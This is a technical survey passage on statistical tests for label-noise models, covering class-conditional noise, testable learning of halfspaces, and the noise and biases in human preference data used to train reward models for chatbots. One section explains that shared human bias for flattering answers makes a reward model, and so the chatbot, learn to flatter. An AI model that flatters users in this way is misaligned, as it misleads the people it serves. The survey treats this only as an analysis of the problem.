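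The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. If the standard error is 0.05, the same size as the first volunteer's shift, the test detects the unequal rates 17 percent of the time. Four times as many training examples would halve the standard error and raise the power to about 52 percent, and nine times as many would raise it to about 85 percent.

Averaging over several toss-ups also helps. Poyiadzi and colleagues calculate that the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/k for k randomly chosen toss-ups, assuming their features average to zero. This rate cannot hold for the whole variance, because all k predictions come from the same fitted model, and an error in its intercept shifts them all together.

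In simulations with two bell-shaped clouds of points, the test's power rose with the size of the training set (500 to 5,000 examples), the number of toss-ups (1 to 32), and the gap between the error rates (5 to 20 percentage points). With clean labels and exact toss-ups, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. When the toss-ups' clean probabilities were off by up to 5 or 10 percentage points, the test rejected true null hypotheses too often, though averaging over more toss-ups reduced the problem.

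That repair works only if the expert's errors cancel out. Suppose the photographs an expert considers toss-ups show cats 55 percent of the time. Perfect labels would then give a noisy probability of 0.55, the same as the first volunteer produces on real toss-ups. With more data, the test would become more likely to reject uniform noise, even though every label was correct.

The logistic model can also be wrong, and uniform noise is one cause. At 30 percent noise, the probability of the label "cat" cannot exceed 0.7, but a logistic curve continues towards one. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a more robust formula for the standard error, but that would not correct a biased prediction.

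An appendix sketches a test that uses the true class shares instead of toss-ups. If 80 percent of the photographs show cats and the first volunteer labels 76 percent "cat", some labels must be wrong. But uniform noise of 6.7 percent would also give 76 percent. When the classes aren't equally common, the test can detect noise but not identify its kind.

### A version without the logistic curve

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the null hypothesis and the toss-ups but replaces the single logistic curve with a separate curve fitted around each toss-up, giving nearby examples more weight. This method can follow a boundary of almost any shape, but it converges more slowly than the single curve as data accumulate. Smoothing also introduces a bias, which the method does not correct.

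They compared the two versions on artificial data in which each class consists of two separate clusters. When the four clusters were laid out symmetrically, both tests worked even though the logistic model was wrong. In an asymmetric layout, the logistic version's p-values fell as the training set and the number of toss-ups grew, even when the labels were clean. The more flexible version distinguished clean labels from labels with error rates of 0 and 10 percent, and its power again rose with sample size and the number of toss-ups.

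They also tried the test on real data from a two-floor house. A technician walked through every room carrying wearable sensors and recorded the location along the way. The task was to tell from the sensors' signal strength which floor the technician was on. Readings from the stairs served as the cases where either floor was equally likely, since the stairs lie between the floors.

Yang and colleagues expected no label noise in this dataset. When they assigned the stairs to one of the floors and included those readings in the training data, the p-values fell below the threshold as the number of toss-ups used increased, but the p-values stayed above it when they left the stairs out. They conclude that assigning the stairs to a floor may have introduced noise. The result therefore depended on how they handled the stairs and on their judgment that readings from the stairs were toss-ups.

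The example also shows why rejecting uniform noise does not establish class-conditional noise. Any errors on the stairs are instance-dependent because they occurred in one place. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest extending their test to this kind of noise with examples at several known clean probabilities, such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Under class-conditional noise, the noisy probabilities plotted against the clean ones must lie on a straight line. For the first volunteer the line is 0.2 + 0.7p, where p is the clean probability of "cat". Two levels would determine the line and therefore the error rates, and a third level off that line would be evidence against class-conditional noise. The test requires knowing the clean probabilities.

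### Labels that are too easy to predict

*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) presents a different test, which takes class-conditional noise as its null hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, errors are unpredictable once the true class is known. A photograph of a cat therefore contains no information about whether the volunteer will mislabel it, so no classifier can learn to reproduce the mistakes.

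This puts a limit on how well any classifier f can predict noisy labels that it did not see in training. Among examples of true class i, the prediction and the noisy label are independent, so the probability that they match is

Σⱼ P(f(x) = j | true class i) × Tᵢⱼ ≤ maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ

The left side is a weighted average of the entries in row i of T, and an average cannot exceed its largest entry. If wᵢ is the share of examples in class i, the classifier's error on the noisy labels is therefore at least

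1 − Σᵢ wᵢ × maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the bound for the first volunteer is 1 − (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.15. Even a classifier that always recognises the animal disagrees with 15 percent of the labels. If a classifier disagreed with only 5 percent of them, the photographs would have to contain information about which ones the volunteer mislabels.

The error observed on m held-out examples can fall below the bound by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, the probability that the error falls at least ε below the bound is at most exp(−2mε²).

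#### The result on Clothing1M

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M. They trained a neural network on 500,000 of its million images and used it to predict the noisy labels of the rest. The bound was 0.3817 and the observed error was 0.1605. The paper calls 0.1605 an accuracy but uses it as an error in its formula. With a gap of 0.2212 and about 500,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

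The reported probability depends on trusted labels. Chen and colleagues took T from a confusion matrix that the dataset's creators had published along with refined labels for some of the images. They estimated the class shares from a subset of about 14,000 images with refined labels. They treated both inputs as exact, so the probability covers only chance variation among the held-out images.

Sampling error in T and the class shares probably does not change the conclusion. If both are estimated from about 14,000 images, the bound has a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points, far less than the 22-point gap. Systematic errors are harder to rule out, because the refined images may be unrepresentative or mislabeled, but they would have to be large to change the conclusion. If the correct label is the most common one in every class, the bound equals the overall noise rate. Class-conditional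 noise could then explain the result only if the noise rate were about 16 percent or lower, and Wei and colleagues list an estimate of 38 percent for this dataset. Duplicate images that share a wrong label could also make the noisy labels easier to predict, if copies ended up on both sides of the split.

Without the refined labels, the test could not reject class-conditional noise, because every label in Clothing1M might be correct. T would then be the identity matrix and the bound would be zero, which no error rate can fall below. The network's error of 16 percent would only show that some clothes are hard to classify. From the noisy labels alone, one can conclude that if the noise is class-conditional and the correct label is the most common one in each class, at most about 16 percent of the labels are wrong.

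The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the test "proved" that the noise in Clothing1M differs from instance-independent noise. This conclusion is reasonable if one accepts the refined labels, but the survey does not mention their role in the test.

#### What the test can miss

An error above the bound is not evidence for class-conditional noise, because the classifier may be weak. Even with a perfect classifier, the test can miss noise that varies between examples. For example, the volunteer mislabels 5 percent of sharp cats and 35 percent of blurred ones. The best prediction is "cat" for both kinds, and it disagrees with the volunteer's labels 20 percent of the time on average. A constant error rate of 20 percent for cats gives the same bound, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

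A classifier can fall below the bound only if the most likely label for some examples is not the usual one for their class, as with hairless cats that volunteers mostly label "dog". Each such image can reduce the classifier's mistakes by at most one, so the gap of 22 percentage points implies that at least 22 percent of the images in Clothing1M are of this kind, if the trusted labels are right. This is a much stronger finding than some variation in error rates, and it is a problem for methods that rely on the most common label being correct.

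### Comparing images within a class

The agreement between workers in CIFAR-10N left two explanations open: some classes could be harder than others, or some images within each class could be. The official labels make it possible to test this directly. Wei and colleagues took as their null hypothesis that the noise does not depend on an image's features once its class is known. Their test works as follows:

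1. Train a neural network on CIFAR-10 with the official labels and use it to extract features from the images.
2. Split the images of each official class into five clusters with similar features.
3. Count how often each noisy label occurs in each cluster.
4. Generate artificial labels with the same average T as the human ones but no dependence on features, and count these too.
5. Measure the distance between the human and artificial frequencies in each cluster, and compare it with the distance between two sets of artificial frequencies.

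If the human noise were class-conditional, the two kinds of distance would have the same distribution. Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random alterations of the images and used a t-test to compare the two kinds of distance. The p-value was 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, so they rejected the hypothesis that the noise was class-conditional. They reached a similar conclusion for CIFAR-100N.

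The exact p-value is not very meaningful because all ten repetitions used the same human labels and so are not independent. But a single run should be enough to detect sizeable differences. With 50,000 images split into fifty clusters, each cluster has about 1,000 images, and an error rate of 18 percent measured on that many has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

The test uses the official labels to train the network, to group the images, and to decide which human labels count as errors. The first two uses do not bias the test, because under class-conditional noise, error rates should be the same across any groups within a class that are formed without using the noisy labels. The third could cause a false rejection if the official labels were wrong for many similar images, since correct human labels would then be counted as a cluster of errors. This is unlikely to explain differences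 across the whole dataset, because the estimated error rate of the official labels in the CIFAR-10 test set is about half a percent.

Steps 2 and 3 require official labels. Without them, one could cluster the images and compare their noisy labels, but a cluster with many "dog" labels might contain actual dogs or mislabelled cats.

This test compares error rates, so it can detect patterns that Chen and colleagues' test would miss because no wrong label becomes the most likely one. This matters for CIFAR-10N, where the most common label is wrong for at most 4 percent of images by the estimate described earlier, so a classifier could beat Chen and colleagues' bound by at most 4 percentage points.

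The class-conditional model is false for Wei and colleagues' human labels, but rejecting it does not show how much the dependence on features matters in practice. They also trained classifiers on artificial class-conditional labels with the same average T. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 4.5 to 6 percentage points higher on the artificial labels than on labels from single workers. With DivideMix the difference was less than half a point, and on CIFAR-100 it was only about one point even with ordinary training.

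### Testing only what a learner needs

Instead of asking whether a noise model is true, one can ask whether the data resemble it closely enough for a learning algorithm to succeed. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testing Distributional Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, introduced this approach, called testable learning, for assumptions about the features. Goel and colleagues extended it to assumptions about the noise. Their algorithm, introduced in the first section, has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

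- **Soundness.** If the algorithm accepts, the classifier it returns has an error of at most opt + ε on the observed labels. Here opt is the lowest error that any classifier in a chosen family achieves on those labels, and ε is a small tolerance.
- **Completeness.** If the data really follow the assumed model, the algorithm accepts.

Soundness must hold for any data, including data that violate every assumption. Completeness prevents the algorithm from meeting that condition by always rejecting.

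In the assumed model, the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, a bell curve that looks the same in every direction. A halfspace determines the true labels, so a flat boundary through the origin, the centre of the data, separates the classes. The noise is bounded, with flip rates of at most ½ − c for some constant c.

Under this model, fast algorithms can find a nearly optimal halfspace. If the noise may be adversarial, the best known algorithms take time that grows roughly as d^(1/ε²). A tester lets someone try the fast algorithm first and switch to the slow one only if the data fail the test.

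#### How the tester works

The tester first runs a fast learner to get a candidate halfspace. It then has to show that no rival halfspace fits the observed labels much better. The rival's error minus the candidate's is

P(they disagree) − 2 × P(they disagree and the candidate is wrong)

where "wrong" means that the candidate contradicts the observed label. Suppose the noise is uniform at 30 percent and the candidate is the true boundary. A rival whose boundary is tilted by 18 degrees disagrees with it on 10 percent of Gaussian examples. The candidate is wrong on 30 percent of those, so the rival's error is higher by 0.10 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.04.

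This calculation requires that the share of examples on which the two halfspaces disagree match the angle between them, and that the candidate's mistakes not be concentrated among those examples. The tester has to verify both conditions for every possible rival, but checking rivals one at a time would take time exponential in d. Instead, it cuts the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary, averages simple products of the features in each strip, and compares these averages with their values under a Gaussian distribution. Goel and colleagues prove that if the averages match those values closely enough, no rival can be much better than the candidate.

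Bounded noise needs a different check because the chance of a flip can depend on the features, so the mislabeled points need not look Gaussian. This noise can be modeled by flipping each label with the maximum allowed probability and then restoring some of the flipped labels. The points that stay mislabeled are a subset of a Gaussian sample. The tester therefore checks only that no region contains too many mislabeled points, since restoring labels cannot make a region fail this check.

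For any fixed c, the tester runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, so it is efficient in theory, but the exponent grows as c shrinks.

#### What acceptance certifies

Acceptance guarantees only that the classifier predicts the observed labels almost as well as any halfspace can. Suppose the features are Gaussian and a labeller consistently applies a boundary tilted 18 degrees from the true one. One label in ten is wrong, and all the wrong labels lie in the same region. But the labels fit a halfspace perfectly, and noise-free data are a special case of bounded noise, so completeness requires the tester to accept. It will return a boundary close to the labeller's and correctly certify that this boundary's error on the observed labels is close to zero, even though its error on the true labels is about 10 percent.

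A rejection is also hard to interpret. At least one of the assumptions probably fails, but it could be the Gaussian features or the flat boundary rather than the noise model. There is no particular reason to expect features of real photographs or texts to be Gaussian.

#### Why a flip rate of one half is hard

If every label flips with probability one half, the labels are coin tosses and every classifier has an error of one half. Learning is then trivial because any classifier is optimal. Testing is still hard, because the tester must accept such labels and also certify that no halfspace predicts them better than chance.

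Such a tester could find faint signals in data that look random. Suppose the labels are either coin tosses or related to a halfspace. One could run the tester and measure the error of any classifier it returns. If the labels were coin tosses, the error would be one half. If a halfspace predicted them noticeably better than chance, the tester would have to reject the data or return a classifier that also does better than chance.

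Goel and colleagues give two reasons to think that no efficient algorithm can do this. The first is a reduction from learning with errors, the cryptographic problem of telling slightly corrupted linear equations from random numbers, which researchers widely believe to be hard. The second is a proof that covers statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data. The table shows roughly how running times grow for halfspaces through the origin.

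| Noise model | Learning alone | Learning with a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded, flip rates at most ½ − c** | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| **Bounded, flip rates up to ½** | d to the power log(1/ε), times a factor that depends only on ε | d to the power 1/ε² |
| **Adversarial** | d to the power 1/ε² | d to the power 1/ε² |

When flip rates can reach one half, testing for the bounded noise model takes as long as learning under adversarial noise, so the test no longer saves time.

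#### Boundaries away from the centre

A halfspace through the origin puts exactly half of all Gaussian examples in each class, but few real datasets are split evenly. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) allows the boundary to lie anywhere, so one class can be much rarer than the other. For a fixed bound on the flip rate, the running time is quasi-polynomial. The exponent of d grows with a power of the logarithm of 1/γ or 1/ε, whichever is smaller, where γ is the share of the rarer class. Even without a test, statistical query algorithms need an exponent that grows at least as fast as that logarithm, so much of the extra running time comes from learning rather than testing.

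Their algorithm also cuts the space into strips and compares the number of examples and the averages of simple products in each strip with the Gaussian values. Another check looks for regions where the labels differ from the candidate classifier's predictions more often than the flip-rate bound allows. This check would detect a region where most labels differ from the predictions, but not one where the labels and predictions are wrong in the same way.

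Goel and colleagues left open whether the running time has to grow so quickly as the flip rate approaches one half. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that for statistical query algorithms, the exponent of d in the running time must grow roughly like 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the highest flip rate allowed. The number of examples needed to estimate uniform noise grows in proportion to the same factor, not exponentially in it.

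### Why no test can exclude an adversary

Rejecting a structured noise model from data requires an assumption about the true labels, such as which photographs are ambiguous or what the correct labels are for a subset. Someone who doubts the rejection can always drop that assumption and keep the noise model.

Unrestricted adversarial noise is different because no test can reject it, whatever we assume about the true labels. The adversary could have changed exactly the true labels that differ from the observed ones. Limiting how many labels the adversary can change makes a test possible, but again only with an assumption about the true labels. Suppose a halfspace determines the true labels. If every halfspace disagrees with at least 20 percent of the observed labels, an adversary who can change only 10 percent could not have produced the data. Without any assumption, the observed labels could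 all be true, so even an adversary who changes nothing is consistent with every dataset. The original framework of Rubinfeld and Vasilyan allows arbitrary labels, so it tests only the features.

A dataset that passes a test for a simpler noise model may still have been corrupted by an adversary, because an adversary can choose which labels to change by tossing a coin, and the result looks exactly like uniform noise. An analyst may therefore have to move from uniform to class-conditional noise, or from class-conditional to instance-dependent noise, because of evidence in the data, but can never justify moving in the other direction from the labels alone.

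Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly conclude that noisy examples are not enough for learning without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

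## What comparison data can reveal about errors in human preferences

In human preference data, the label is a person's choice between two answers. The true label is the answer that is better by the developers' intended standard. Developers usually assume that every answer has a numerical score and that people tend to choose the answer with the higher score. This assumption makes some patterns of error testable, because choices among three or more answers have to fit on one scale.

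### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train chatbots on such choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people.
2. Ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict their choices.
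3. Train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1.

The reward model is often a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks who the South African president is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources. The user prefers the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious, so this choice alone doesn't show which property mattered.

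To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about errors. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, here with a rationality parameter β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The r's are the scores of the two answers. If β is zero, people choose between the answers at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the one with the higher score. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

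The formula contains only the product of β and the score gap, so the data cannot determine either one separately. A gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 1 with β = 2 both mean that people choose A 88.1 percent of the time. A careful person with a slight preference can therefore produce the same data as a less careful person with a strong one. If two people are known to share the same scores, their choices show which one is more careful and by what factor. Otherwise, the person whose choices are closer to even may have weaker preferences rather than be less careful.

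Adding the same number to every score also changes nothing, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that only differences in reward are identifiable. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, that number can vary from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another.

### Errors that shrink with the gap and errors that don't

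Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the gap between two answers' scores is larger. If we set β to 1, they choose the lower-scored answer 27 percent of the time at a gap of 1, 12 percent at a gap of 2 and 2 percent at a gap of 4. This noise is instance-dependent, and it is bounded only if the gap always stays above some positive minimum, because the error rate approaches one half as the gap approaches zero.

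People may also click the wrong button, however obvious the better answer is. That adds uniform noise with a constant flip rate e:

P(A preferred to B) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(r_A − r_B)

Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and people flip one choice in ten. They choose A over B with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.881 = 0.805, and B over C equally often. They choose A over C with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.982 = 0.886.

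An analyst who assumes no flips would read the 0.805 as a gap of 1.42. The gap between A and C should then be 2.83, which predicts a probability of 0.944 instead of 0.886. With 400 comparisons of each pair, the difference would be about three standard errors, so the data would probably reveal the mistake.

The table extends the example to other curves. Each row fits the two adjacent pairs exactly and then predicts the third.

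| Assumed errors | Predicted probability of A over C |
|---|---|
| Gaussian curve | 0.957 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.944 |
| Cauchy curve, with many large errors | 0.892 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% flips | 0.886 |

The first two rows are clearly wrong, but it would take a very large sample to tell the last two apart. Three answers are not enough to test the flip model when the flip rate is unknown, because the model then has three unknowns (two gaps and the flip rate) and only three probabilities to fit. Four answers make a test possible, since they give six probabilities for four unknowns. Answers that differ greatly in quality also help, because the flip model levels off at 90 percent while the Cauchy curve continues towards 100.

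Even the right curve does not reveal the cause of the errors. Flipping 10 percent of choices at random would produce the same probabilities as tossing a coin for 20 percent of them, since half of the tosses would give the other answer. The probabilities would also be the same if nobody flipped a choice but a tenth of the people had exactly the opposite preferences. Repeated choices by the same people could expose this minority, who would consistently disagree with the rest, but could not distinguish flips from coin tosses.

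Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem with a person who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts. This may reflect a weak preference, which they consider a defensible basis for training, but the person may also have no real preference or be reacting to the wording or order of the answers. They argue that random utility models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry, do not distinguish these cases. For example, if the order is randomised, someone who always chooses A when it comes first and half the time when it comes second will also choose A about 75 percent of the time. Recording the order lets an experimenter detect this pattern.

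### Why robust training needs the flip rate

A model that ignores flips underestimates the gaps between scores. With a flip rate of 10 percent, no answer can win more than 90 percent of its comparisons, so the model never estimates a gap above 2.2. In the example, it would estimate the gap between A and C as 2.05 instead of 4 from their direct comparison.

Robust preference losses try to undo this. The ordinary training loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), where z is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's. One robust version replaces σ(z) with e + (1 − 2e) × σ(z), which is forward correction applied to preferences. Another uses

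[(1 − e) × ℓ(z) − e × ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the choices people would have made without them. Similar corrections work for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Both formulas contain e, so the user has to supply it. A single pair barely narrows it down, because a probability of 0.805 fits any flip rate from zero to just under 19.5 percent. The comparison of A with C lowers the upper limit to 11.4 percent, the share of people who chose C. Within that range, the score gaps add up only if the flip rate is 10 percent. At 5 percent, for instance, the gap would be 1.65 for each adjacent pair, which adds up to 3.30, but 2.56 for A and C. This estimate depends on the assumed curve. If the Cauchy curve were correct, the same calculation would give a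 flip rate above zero even if no choices had been flipped.

### Testing whether choices fit one scale

The Bradley-Terry model makes a prediction about every loop of answers. For three answers it is

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

In the example with flips, the left side is 0.074 and the right side is 0.034, so the model is false. The model can't be tested without loops, because if people compare only A with B and B with C, then whatever the two probabilities are, some set of scores fits them exactly.

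This is a serious limitation for human feedback. A dataset with two answers per prompt contains no loops, because nobody compares answers to different prompts. A reward model links the prompts by assuming that answers with similar features get similar scores, but a poor fit could come from inadequate features as easily as from errors in the preferences.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test for data that contain loops. It estimates the squared distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry model. Pairs with only one comparison contribute nothing to the test statistic, because one choice is not enough to distinguish a poor fit from chance. If people compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest average deviation that any test can reliably detect scales as 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the comparisons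 per pair halves it.

The test does not need every pair. With randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons it needs grows roughly like k × n × log n, the same rate as the number needed to estimate the scores. The test cannot detect deviations in pairs that nobody compared.

Makur and Singh tried the test on sports results, where home advantage can affect who wins much as the order of two answers can affect which one a labeller prefers. Results from matches between eight national cricket teams mostly failed the test, which they attribute partly to home advantage. American football results did better over short periods but failed over long ones, probably because the teams' strength changed. A model that gives each item a single score can fail on preference data for similar reasons, for example if the labellers' instructions change.

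*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach from the Bradley-Terry curve to any given curve that runs from 0 to 1 and meets certain smoothness conditions. The flip model does not qualify as it stands, because its curve levels off at e and 1 − e. The test fits scores to one half of the data and measures the misfit on the other half.

They applied the test to votes from the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare answers from two chatbots. The items compared are the chatbots, so the data contain many loops. They split the data at random many times and set a threshold that data from the assumed model would exceed about 5 percent of the time. With few chatbots, about 10 percent of the splits exceeded it. With 21 chatbots, around 60 percent did, for both the Bradley-Terry and the Gaussian curve. One score per chatbot therefore describes the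 larger group poorly. The cause could be careless votes, but it could also be that some chatbots are better at programming and others at poetry.

#### Choices among more than two answers

When labellers pick the best of several answers, the Bradley-Terry model extends to the multinomial logit model, which assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, adding an option does not change the relative popularity of the others. If people choose A twice as often as B, they must still do so when C is also available. The assumption can fail if C is nearly a copy of A, because C then takes a larger share of A's votes than of B's.

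Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved lower bounds on the number of choices needed to test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Let δ be the distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest model that obeys IIA. A test that covers every possible subset of n options needs at least on the order of √(n × 2ⁿ)/δ² choices, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so adding two options about doubles the requirement. If people only compare pairs, the bound is far lower, at about n/δ².

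These bounds describe the worst case, in which a violation could be in any subset. A test aimed at one suspected violation can need much less data. But Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which older tests often rejected data that obeyed the rule, even with very large samples, and often accepted data that violated it.

#### Transitivity

Tests of stochastic transitivity make weaker assumptions because they do not specify an error curve. In the weak form, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. The strong form also requires the majority for A over C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two majorities. According to Makur and Singh's 2024 paper, earlier work established how many samples such tests need when the experimenter chooses the comparisons one at a time.

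Any model in which the probability rises with the score gap satisfies both forms of transitivity. That includes the flip model, where 0.886 is larger than 0.805, so a transitivity test cannot detect uniform flips. A failed test doesn't prove that anyone made an error. Suppose one third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

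### Errors that look like quality

None of these tests can detect a bias that adds to the score. Suppose answer A has a quality of 3 and answer B a quality of 2, but B flatters the reader, which is worth another 2 points to the people choosing. They choose B 73 percent of the time, as if it were better by 1 point. The probabilities would be the same if B had a quality of 4 and nobody cared about flattery.

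This holds for any number of answers and comparisons. If flattery or length adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, the totals still lie on one scale, so every loop balances and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. A reward model trained on these choices learns the total, so the chatbot learns to flatter. Asking more people does not help if they share the taste, as with the volunteers who all mistook hairless cats for dogs. Robust losses do not help either, because they correct random flips and these errors are systematic.

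An experiment can measure how much length affects people's choices, for instance by padding answers with sentences that add no information. But people may value a longer explanation for good reasons, so the choices alone cannot show whether the effect is an error or whether the developers' standard should include length.

Almost everyone agrees that the order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality. An experimenter who finds that people favour the first answer can therefore call this a bias without knowing which answer is better. That conclusion still relies on an assumption from outside the data, but a fairly safe one.

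People can also judge by different standards under the same instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each person's choices could be consistent over time, so consistency checks would not detect the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how groups respond to the same items, or asking people how they understood the criterion.

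### What a correct error model still leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the reward unlimited comparisons can reveal when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and β is known. It covers tasks with many steps, where each step earns a reward and people compare sequences of steps by their total reward, with later steps counting for less.

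| What people compare | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| **Any sequences, with Bradley-Terry errors** | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| **Complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors** | Rewards of steps that no run can reach, and some shifts of reward between steps |
| **Complete runs, without errors** | At least all of the above, and the scale |

The shifts in the second row are called potential shaping. For example, adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it, adjusted for discounting, when leaving would not change comparisons of complete runs. This ambiguity is harmless if developers only want the best behaviour in the same task, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best.

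Comparisons with errors reveal more about people's preferences than comparisons without them. If people never made mistakes, they would always choose A over B and B over C, whether the scores were 4, 2 and 0 or 4, 3 and 0. The difference can matter when comparing a chatbot that always produces B with one that produces A or C with equal probability and so averages 2 points. The two are equally good under the first set of scores, but the one that always produces B is better under the second. With Bradley-Terry errors, people would choose B over C 88 percent of the time under the first set and 95 percent under the second, so their choices would show which scores are right.

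This advantage comes from assuming that the error rate depends on the gap in a known way. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend very heavily on the precise structure of the errors and on unlimited data. They also think people are unlikely to follow the assumed process perfectly.

### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

If the error model is unknown, the ambiguity is much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule, biases included, that turns what the person wants into what they do. They assume an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

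Even then, observation alone rules out no reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. An AI system that optimises a reward function chosen only for fitting the behaviour could do very badly. Whatever the system does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. They argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

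- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any correct explanation must also produce. A realistic account of human goals and biases would take a longer program. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a realistic account adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity also cannot rule out the reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner does the opposite of what would achieve it.

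The claim about simplicity is less certain than the claim about observation, because program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that has no agreed definition.

For preference data, we can rule out the most extreme alternatives, including the reversed scores, by making the modest assumption that people choose the better of two answers more often than not. The calculation from three labellers needed a similar assumption, that one volunteer does better than chance. But the assumption about preferences has to hold for every kind of answer, and it fails where most people choose a flattering answer over a better one.

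Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation. They do not consider the task hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions.

Other researchers have tried to make such assumptions precise. Some model specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the distant future, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. This works only for biases someone has thought to include. Another idea is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

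A more direct reply is to learn how people err on tasks where their goals are known, then apply the learned planner where their goals are unknown. For chatbot answers, researchers could measure the effect of flattery on questions with known answers. If flattery added 2 points there, they could subtract 2 points from every flattering answer, which would correctly put A 1 point ahead of B in the earlier example.

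This replaces an assumption about preferences with one that the bias is the same in both settings. If flattery were worth only half a point on questions of taste, B would really be half a point better, and subtracting 2 points would rank the wrong answer first. The comparisons on questions of taste would not show the mistake.

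## Measured inconsistency in human preference datasets

Some published figures on the quality of preference data measure how often people disagree with one another. Others measure how often one person changes their answer to the same question, or how often a choice departs from a standard, such as a model's prediction. Only comparison with a trusted standard gives an error rate, but the other figures can still provide evidence against particular noise models.

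### Disagreement between annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences between scores. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference.

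| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs judged** | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| **Diverging pairs** | 39% | 24% |
| **Pairs with strong preferences on both sides** | 11% | 15% |
| **Agreement (weighted kappa)** | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so it overstates how much annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues put those samples back.

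These figures measure disagreement between people and, on their own, are compatible with uniform noise. If ties are ignored, four annotators with identical preferences who each flipped 12 percent of their choices at random would disagree on 40 percent of pairs.

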